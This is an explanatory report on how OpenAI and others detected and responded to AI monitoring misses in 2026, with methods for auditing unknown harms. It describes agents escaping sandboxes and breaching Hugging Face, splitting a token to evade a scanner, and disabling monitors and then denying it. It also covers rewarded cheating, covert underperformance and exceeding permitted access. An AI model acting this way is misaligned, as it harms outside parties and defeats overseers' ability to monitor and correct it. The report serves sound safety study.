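The critics seem right when the planner can test hundreds of drafts against the monitor, and the defenders seem right when it gets a single attempt at a narrow task. The hospital can move closer to the second case by limiting how many plans the planner may submit for each task and by hiding the monitor's verdicts from it. Correcting the monitor as quickly as the planner can search is harder. A planner can run a new search in an afternoon. Sangfor can update its monitor within a day of confirming a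 failure, but the hospital took eight months to discover the clinic shortages.

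## What have AI developers done with the misses they found in 2026?

OpenAI took eleven days to notice its best-known miss of 2026, while the hospital took eight months to notice its own. By then OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems and finished what they were doing there. OpenAI has published more than other developers about what it did with its misses, though most of the account comes from the company itself.

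In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. A large model reviewed what each agent had seen, its written reasoning and its actions, and passed the worrying cases to people. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but a monitor with that coverage could still miss much of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reviews. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in real traffic.

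### Failures that earlier tests missed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that can work on one problem for days or weeks. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this barrier, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in it and posted the results on GitHub.

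In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token (a kind of password). The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A reviewer judging each step separately might have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, after finding that its models got worse at this as sessions went on. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and ask the user to look.

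OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but gave no numbers. In a footnote, OpenAI said the model did not necessarily try the same thing again, because its behaviour is partly random and the environments could not be rebuilt perfectly. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to chance differences in what the model did.

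OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it ran. The low rating may be right, since the command would have affected only that environment. But to avoid outcome bias, the rating should depend on what the command would have done if it had worked.

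### The breach of Hugging Face

On the day it published that post, OpenAI concluded that other OpenAI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Most of the agents' activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped their sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

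OpenAI's August technical report lists several earlier signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a server as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. Eight days later, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

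This failure differed from the clinic shortages because the responders had an alert and had correctly worked out where the activity came from, but they seem to have misjudged how serious it was. The leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A better detector would not have fixed either problem, but a rule that such a run must stop until someone senior has examined it might have fixed both.

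Anyone judging the 27 June decision now knows what happened in July. OpenAI says "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. To judge how bad the decision was, auditors would need a blind re-review of the alert.

According to Diario TI, a technology news site, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no misalignment monitors running on these evaluations. Such monitors look for conduct such as deceiving people or acting without permission. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. Retraining the March monitor on every known miss would therefore have made no difference to these runs.

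OpenAI patched the server before the breach. On 5 and 6 July it removed a shared password from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new message board, where they wrote notes as folder names instead of in files, and they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. This looks very much like the nearest unblocked strategy, since OpenAI had closed only the routes it knew about and the agents still had the same reason to look for a way out.

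### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for similar behaviour. OpenAI says hindsight improved the search's recall, the share of relevant cases it finds. Studying the miss helped because investigators then knew what to look for. The improvement does not show how good the search's recall is for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet described.

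The search showed that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the correct answer. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. The cheating went undetected, and each reward made similar behaviour more likely.

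OpenAI could remove one apparent cause of the cheating without predicting what agents will do next. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks from the test, or giving agents an acceptable way to report them, would reduce the pressure to cheat. The hospital could similarly reduce the pressure on its planner by counting harm to the clinics in the planner's score.

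OpenAI also ran Auto-Review, an existing automated reviewer that checks agents' actions in its products, on some of the records from the breach. OpenAI found that Auto-Review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that the most valuable change was to turn on monitoring where there had been none.

### The monitoring system of 29 October

On 29 October OpenAI described a much larger system that covers training, evaluations and internal use. It has four layers, and the earlier layers use less computing power than the later ones.

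| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes | The model's internal activations |
| 1 | A reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the ability to run code in isolation |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records |

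OpenAI sets the probes to flag as much as possible and sends a random 5% of the traffic they clear to the reviewer model. It sends traffic from its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex straight to the reviewer, bypassing the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

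The third layer helps with misses caused by missing evidence. An agent's transcript may leave out something that a network log records, just as the hospital planner's summary left out the clinics. The second layer has separate security investigators, which look for cases that need intervention, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying. That division could keep an odd but harmless case from being dropped because it isn't urgent.

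False alarms still limit what people can do with the alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Other traffic produces urgent alerts during working hours, except internal Codex traffic, for which urgent alerts are switched off. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help when nobody answers, but it would not have helped on 27 June if the people who answered had dismissed the alert.

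OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, which are records of misbehaviour written by an AI model. Recorded incidents are real, but there are few of them and the developers know them well. Simulated attacks can go beyond those incidents, but only as far as the attackers can imagine. Synthetic transcripts are plentiful but may contain clues that real ones lack. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other versions, Terra and Luna, partly because it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. It gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't compare the system with its predecessor or with anybody else's.

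### The replay test

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

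The test was worth running because a failure would have shown OpenAI that its repairs didn't work even on the case that prompted them. OpenAI can also repeat the test after every update to check that the system still catches that case.

But a pass is weak evidence about the next incident, because the developers built the system after studying this one. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a monitor that detects many kinds of escape would pass the replay 99% of the time, and a monitor that detects only this one would pass 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that OpenAI has the broader monitor by only 1.04, whereas a failure would have cut those odds to a fifth. The imbalance will be similar whenever both kinds of monitor are likely to pass.

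The replay also doesn't show how much OpenAI learned from the miss. The original evaluations had no misalignment monitors, so the March monitor might have raised an alert too if someone had connected it. OpenAI could find out by running the March monitor on the same record. The result with Auto-Review gives some reason to think the March monitor would have caught at least part of the activity.

An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself. A replay can measure when the message would have arrived, but the staff in June received a message and let the run continue. A replay also can't show how agents would respond to being caught, and live agents might have tried another route after an interruption. In July OpenAI had rerun the model itself, which allows such responses but makes it hard to compare the old run with the new one. Each method partly avoids the other's weakness, so a developer would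 do well to use both.

Finally, the published result is a single detection, reported without a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged nearly every run would also have passed. OpenAI's staff presumably know how many alerts they get on a normal day, and publishing that number would make the 30 minutes much easier to interpret.

### An escape in September and two lost monitors in October

A real event in September gives better evidence. OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses, and a model reached the internet through it during a training run. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

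This test was unplanned and, unlike the replay, it included the human response. The route differed from the one in July, but the harm type was the same, since a model had again left a closed environment to reach the internet. In the hospital example, this is like the monitor catching a staff rota that moved night shifts to the clinics after the monitor's developers had studied the supplier plan. The case is an encouraging sign that monitors can catch new versions of a known harm, but it is only one example, and an escape that the monitors missed might not be on the public record.

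Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring during routine engineering work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything there. The agent first decided that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, but later changed its mind and told a second agent to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

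In the second case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra had to copy some existing code into a new setting. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it loosened this instruction to "as appropriate" when it passed the work to a helper. The agent and its helper then both read the phrase as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent wrongly answered that it hadn't removed the monitor.

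Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts its security team, and nothing automatically stopped either run. A lower rating is understandable because neither agent was attacking anything, but a scale based on visible damage can underrate the loss of a monitor, since the damage comes later, when other misbehaviour gets through. These cases resemble the clinic shortages more than the September escape, because the work looked ordinary and the harm came from something that had gone missing.

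OpenAI first added specific instructions to Auto-Review about keeping misalignment monitoring in place. It had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get around security measures. The new instructions should help with the next agent that removes a monitor, but Auto-Review might still miss one that shortens how long a system keeps its logs or gives a safety team fewer hours to object.

OpenAI's other planned fix is broader. The company had also seen several agents, while monitored themselves, launch new work with monitoring turned off. It intends to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work. Any work that doesn't meet this requirement would be shut down automatically. The rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising why a monitor disappeared. The hospital could similarly refuse to consider any supply plan that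 lacks stock figures from the clinics.

OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what the agents did. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have had a particular tendency to evade it. The company plans to compare matched test cases, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their activations. The right fix depends on the cause. Better instructions could correct a misunderstanding, but they might only teach an evasive agent which excuses no longer work.

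### Why flagged training samples keep their reward

OpenAI keeps samples that set off a monitor in training and leaves their rewards unchanged, because penalising reasoning that reveals misbehaviour can teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned of this risk.

This protects the monitor, but it also means that an agent that cheats and gets full marks from the task's own grader keeps those marks even if the monitor caught it. Staff have to use the alert less directly, for instance by repairing the task so that the cheat stops working for every later attempt. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks its monitors' flags throughout training and uses them to investigate problems and decide whether a run should continue.

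Comparing models by how often monitors flag them can still introduce some selection pressure. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better behaviour, and that may be right. But Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including Astra have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour or better concealment, so the comparison also needs a measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour in each model. OpenAI says it tests this during training and before release.

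### The outside review and other developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated the monitor could have checked only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. The researchers also found ways agents could, in principle, have avoided the monitor or switched it off.

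A replay may not reveal the kind of weakness found here, because a monitor can do very well on every record it receives while some agents' work never reaches it. The researchers looked for such gaps without waiting for an agent to use them, so OpenAI could close them before they caused a miss.

The public knows only part of what the outside evaluators found. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two groups that reviewed its monitoring system agreed to publish a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so their results don't describe the one OpenAI announced in October. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one fix. METR first announced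 that all of them were fixed, then corrected this on 29 October. Neither group has checked the fixes.

Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that after OpenAI's miss in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own past cyber evaluations for misses. It found three in which its models had hacked real organisations. A misunderstanding had left the test environments connected to the open internet, so the models didn't have to escape. The model stopped in one case after recognising that its target was real, but carried on in the other two. One of the harmful software packages it published was downloaded 15 times.

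An organisation can evidently find misses before anyone complains by searching its own records for a failure that occurred at another organisation. The hospital could do this whenever another network reports a harmful plan. This works only for harms that somebody has already found and where the old records still exist.

Most other published monitoring work addresses a different problem, screening what people ask a model to do. Examples include Anthropic's classifiers, Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks, and Sangfor's updates. Sangfor published scores on both new and earlier threats, which OpenAI has not done for its misalignment monitors. There is less public evidence on how companies other than OpenAI change their monitors after one of their own agents misbehaves, and little from any of them on retraining the people who read the alerts.

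### What has changed since October?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. OpenAI has also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. These teams can find new routes before a model in training does, but they are still looking for escapes and forbidden contact, the kinds of harm seen in July.

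OpenAI also turns the failures it finds into fixed tests that it repeats on later models. For its GPT-6.2 models, these tests cover bypassing restrictions, misleading users, taking destructive or unauthorised actions, and obeying improper requests from other agents. Several of these categories match the year's incidents, and they describe mechanisms broadly enough to include cases that look different.

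A model may recognise such a test and change its behaviour. One OpenAI study found that models that often reason about what an evaluator wants respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests seem useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how often a model will fail in real use.

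*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find failures that nobody has listed by studying how users respond to an AI system. An annoyed correction can reveal a mistake that no test covers. But the method needs a user who notices that something went wrong, and at the hospital the people who ran short of supplies never spoke to the planner.

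## How can an organisation tell whether it is preparing only for past harms?

Most of OpenAI's repairs in 2026 began after somebody noticed a failure, just as the hospital network's began after the clinic shortages. An organisation can pass every test built from such failures and still overlook another kind of harm. It can check for this in several ways, the easiest of which takes an afternoon and requires only the case library.

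### Counting the types that appear once

Suppose the hospital's library now holds 60 misses, which the auditors have sorted into types by mechanism. Nine of the 60 are the only case of their type. Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this count to estimate how likely it is that the next recorded miss will be of a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ misses that are the only one of their type ÷ all recorded misses = 9/60 = 15%

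This works because a miss picked at random from the library has a nine in 60 chance of being of a type that doesn't appear among the other 59. Such a miss would have looked new if it had arrived last. The next miss has roughly the same chance of being a new type.

The estimate depends on how finely the auditors divide the types. If they gave every miss its own type, it would be 100%, and if they put all 60 under "bad planning", it would be zero. They should settle the types before anyone counts. Even then, 60 cases give only a rough estimate, and the true chance could easily be below 10% or above 20%. The estimate also covers only harms that audits discover, which are mostly those that appear quickly.

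The bigger problem is that the method assumes that the source of misses stays the same. Suppose the network has 100 misses a year, 85 of known types and 15 of new ones, and a retrained monitor stops 90% of the known types. If nothing else changes, about 24 misses remain, which is a good outcome even though 64% of them are new. But if the planner replaces every blocked plan with one that causes a new type of harm, the network still has 100 misses, and more than 90 of them are new. In either case, the old records would have put the share of new types at 15%.

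The network can check for such a change by making the estimate from older misses and testing it on newer ones. If the estimate from the first 40 misses is 15%, about three of the next 20 should be of new types. Eight would suggest that the planner's harms are changing, although chance could still explain it with numbers this small.

### Training on the past and testing on what came later

An organisation can use a time split to measure how well training would have prepared it for the harms that came next. It picks a past date, trains a copy of its monitor on the misses it had discovered by then, and tests the copy on harmful plans the organisation approved later. The instructions, checklist items and AI-written variants must also date from before the split, because material written afterwards may reflect the misses used in the test.

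Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed tests of this kind for the safeguards that screen language models' inputs and outputs. New kinds of failure keep appearing after products are released, so they wanted a changing collection of small "emerging failure tests", drawn from research papers, online forums and reports of security weaknesses. Independent organisations would keep some of these tests private. As new tests arrived, some older ones would join the standard set. In slides for a July 2024 workshop talk, also titled *BELLS*, Dorn and Variengien (2024) sketch a chart of a safeguard's accuracy on failures that appear after its training and label the shortfall a "generalization gap".

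The chart illustrates an idea and doesn't report a measurement. Dorn and colleagues left tests for emerging failures to future work, but they did build a test for safeguards that watch agents. It uses 200 records of an agent playing text adventure games. In half of the records, the agent was instructed to behave unethically.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the much larger successor to that project, compared 33 safeguards from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, speed and cost. The results show which safeguards do best on known problems, but they don't measure how well those safeguards will cope with later ones. The best safeguard varied with the problem. Specialised classifiers matched the best general-purpose models at spotting harmful content, general-purpose models usually did better on jailbreaks, and two specialised detectors led on prompt injection (instructions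 hidden in material that a model reads).

The hospital could run a time split if it knew of 40 of its misses by the chosen date and approved the other 20 harmful plans after that date. To learn how the monitor does on unseen cases from the same period, it first trains a copy on 30 of the early misses, tests it on the other ten, and repeats this until each early miss has been in the test once. Then it trains a copy on all 40 and tests it on the later 20. Every copy should flag the same share of ordinary plans.

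Suppose the copies catch 32 of the 40 early misses (80%) and 9 of the 20 later ones (45%). That is a bad result, though with so few cases the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points. The auditors should then read the 11 later misses that the copies also failed to catch. If most of them shift a burden onto the clinics in an unfamiliar way, more varied training cases could help. If most are new types of harm, the network needs to look for harms it doesn't yet know about.

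The copy must never have gone live. A live monitor would score zero on its own misses however good it was, because they are the plans it failed to flag. The test period must also be far enough in the past for slow harms to have surfaced, since a test on last month's plans would contain mostly quick harms.

### Leaving one type out

The hospital can treat a known type of harm as if it were new, because it can't wait for the planner to produce enough new types for a good test. It removes every case of that type from the training data, along with the harmless cases that closely resemble them and any instruction or checklist item that describes the type. It then retrains a copy of the monitor and measures how much of the withheld type the copy catches. Testing ten types this way would take seven to ten days of computing if the retrainings run one after another and each takes the 16 to 24 hours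 that Sangfor needed for an update.

The copy's detection rate on the withheld type means little by itself, so the network should compare it with the rates of an untrained monitor and a monitor trained on every type. In this invented example, all three monitors flag 0.5% of ordinary plans, and the other percentages are the share of harmful plans each monitor catches.

| Type withheld | Untrained monitor | Trained on all other types | Trained on all types |
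|---|---|---|---|
| Burden moved onto people the summary leaves out | 40% | 55% | 85% |
| The same saving counted twice | 40% | 41% | 80% |
| Patient data sent outside the network | 50% | 30% | 90% |

Training on other harms brought a third of the possible improvement on burden-shifting and almost none on double counting. The worst result was on data leaks, where the monitor caught fewer cases than before any training. *AutoMonitor-Bench* found a similar rise in misses on specification gaming, but much of that rise came from a higher threshold for raising an alert. Holding the alert rate steady rules out that explanation.

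Staff can make this test too easy by accident. If the library lists burdens moved onto clinics and burdens moved onto contractors as separate types, withholding only one leaves a similar type in the training data, so staff should withhold related types together. An AI model may also have to write extra cases for the rarer types, and the monitor could then learn to recognise that model's style. To reduce this risk, Waibl and colleagues paraphrased their AI-written examples of harmful content.

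The test can also help the network choose between methods. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes worked better when the model first received a prompt about the task. The advantage was particularly clear when training data were scarce or differed from the test data. A network that compared methods only on familiar cases might underrate prompted probes.

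Testing reviewers this way takes more work, because each withheld type needs a new group of people who haven't studied it. The network could leave one or two types out of the ordinary course and test for them at the end. The results for both people and monitors are probably optimistic, because every withheld type is one that somebody has discovered, and the types nobody has found may be harder to see.

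### Auditing plans that nobody flagged

A random audit can find a harm that isn't in the library. Auditors draw 300 plans at random from those that neither the reviewer nor the monitor flagged. They wait long enough for slow harms to appear, then find out what each plan did, including at sites not listed in its file.

Suppose the auditors find no harm in a sample of 300 unflagged plans. If 1% of unflagged plans were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The network can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If the auditors recognise only 60% of the harms they look at, the limit rises to about 1.7%, because at that rate they would detect harm in only about 1% of plans.

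Whether 300 plans are enough depends on how common the harm is. The network reviewed 1,000 plans and left 850 unflagged, of which 40 were harmful. A sample of 300 unflagged plans would contain about 14 harmful ones, and auditors who recognise 60% of them would find eight or nine. In the example with 100,000 plans a year, the original monitor let through only 20 harmful ones. A sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of containing even one, and the network would have to audit around 15,000 plans to put a limit on a rate that low. If each audit takes four hours, even 300 audits take 1,200 hours, or about eight months of full-time work for one person.

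A clean audit also doesn't rule out harms that auditors can't recognise. The network can estimate how often auditors recognise harmful plans by planting some in the sample, but these will involve only the kinds of harm it already knows about.

The auditors should compare each harm they find with those in the library. Six harmful plans out of 300 would suggest a rate of about 2%. If all six shifted burdens onto clinics, the network would know that its existing training needs improvement. If four were of types missing from the library, it would know that its training has concentrated on the wrong harms.

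OpenAI uses probes to screen most of its AI agents' activity, and NDTV Profit reports that a random 5% of what the probes clear goes on for further review. OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Another AI model does the review, and it may have its own blind spots. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also checks its monitors with audits of current internal traffic and with simulated attacks.

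A 5% sample is much more likely to catch a repeated failure than a single one. If the probes never flag some new kind of misbehaviour, each occurrence has a one in twenty chance of reaching the reviewer model. The misbehaviour has to occur 14 times before the reviewer is more likely than not to have received an example, and 59 times before the chance reaches 95%. If the reviewer detects only 60% of the examples it receives, it takes 23 and 99 occurrences to reach the same chances of detection.

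Smaller samples are even less likely to catch misbehaviour. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic checks 0.2% of the traffic in one part of its internal traffic, and that the incidents in its cyber evaluations occurred in that part. At that rate, a kind of misbehaviour has to occur about 350 times to have an even chance of appearing in the sample.

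### Searching without a list of harms

Most plans picked by random sampling are harmless. *Hodoscope*, the tool that works without a list of harms, is meant to find suspicious behaviour sooner. It relies on misbehaviour often being more common in one group of records than in others. For example, one AI model might exploit a loophole that other models don't.

The tool works in several steps. A language model reduces each of an agent's actions to two short lines, one on what the agent did and one on the apparent reason, leaving out details of the particular task. Another model turns these summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar actions have similar numbers, and software plots them on a flat map. For each point p on the map, the tool then calculates

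Δ(p) = density of this group's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

Areas with a high value appear in red, and a person clicks on points there to read the original actions. The tool can also suggest a reading order that favours actions in the red areas far from those it has already suggested, so the person doesn't keep reading similar ones.

The developers measured how far down the tool's reading order the first confirmed misbehaviour appeared, which they called "rank to first hit", and compared this with random order. They used records of more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks.

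| Benchmark | Misbehaviour | Rank with *Hodoscope* | Rank in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copying the original code from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Changing the tests | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | Looking up the fix in the project's history | 3 | 29 |

Only the Commit0 problem was a new discovery, as the developers already knew about the other two. Commit0 asks agents to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers have removed, but the old code was still in the project's history. After the makers closed this loophole, one model's score (MiniMax-M2.5) fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In a separate check, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 called an agent's look at the SWE-bench history "a routine investigation step" and recognised the cheating only after reading a report of the problem.

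These ranks help only if a person recognises misbehaviour on sight, which is reasonable to expect with an agent that copies the answer. But someone might approve the hospital's supplier plan even if it were the first of a thousand they read. The tool also needs groups to compare, so the hospital would have to set its planner's proposals beside those of an older version or of human planners. A harm that is equally common in every group won't stand out, and one that happened once may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Many clusters will be harmless differences in style.

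Giving a search's findings to a monitor straight away can make the monitor worse. The six examples from the ImpossibleBench search helped weaker monitors but hurt GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four models tested. Its detection rate fell from 86% to 58% with 5% false alarms. The developers suggest that the examples may have made it focus too much on particular tricks. If so, even a search for unknown harms can leave a monitor prepared mainly for harms already found.

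Another approach starts from how people react. In work OpenAI published early in 2026, Sheahan had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the chatbot had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and got one that deleted all their data. In another, the chatbot kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do. More capable models were better at finding such failures without raising false alarms.

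A search limited to conversations where mood worsens can miss most violations, even if violations are twice as likely there as in the rest. For example, if mood worsens in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations.

Harm to people other than the user is especially easy to miss this way. Sheahan describes a user who wanted help rewriting a message that asked somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in scams. The search found the conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". So the hospital should watch for reactions from the clinics as well as from the managers who use the planner. Emergency orders, borrowed supplies and complaints to head office could all point to a harmful plan before anyone has traced the cause.

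Staff who work with the AI system should also have an easy way to report anything odd. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI account of a new kind of failure that its researchers noticed but its monitors did not flag.

### How much effort should go to unknown harms?

Time spent on audits and open-ended searches leaves the network less time to train people to spot burden-shifting. Automated checks also cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between kinds of work.

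OpenAI measures alignment with fixed tests for known risks, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke failures. *BELLS*, *Hodoscope* and Sheahan's work all offer ways to look for unfamiliar failures. None of them measured which split of effort between known and unknown harms prevents the most damage, so choosing a split is a matter of judgement.

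The value of looking for unknown harms depends mainly on whether they recur. Suppose 100 hours of extra reviewer training would prevent five burden-shifting harms next year, while 100 hours of audits would uncover one new type of harm. If the new type occurs ten times a year and training can then halve that number, the audits also prevent five harms a year, starting somewhat later. If it was a one-off, they prevent none. An advantage of training on known harms is that the network can estimate the benefit beforehand.

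The hospital might reasonably start by spending a quarter of its hours on unknown harms, with most of those hours going to random audits. It should raise that share if audits keep finding types of harm that aren't in the library, if new types account for most of a time-split gap, or if the monitor does worse than an untrained one on withheld types. It should spend more on known harms if reviewers still approve many planted copies of library cases, or if nearly everything the audits find is familiar. If the problem is a missing document or an overruled objection, it should spend the hours on changing the rules instead.

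The count of misses by department is a poor guide to where to audit. If the network audits purchasing most, it will find most of its misses there and may then audit purchasing even more. Some audits should stay random whatever the recent results, and one audit of 300 plans that finds no misses is not a good reason to stop auditing.

The network should also audit more for several months after changing the planner or letting it draft 200 plans instead of ten. The earlier estimates are based on the old arrangement, and the new one may produce other harms.
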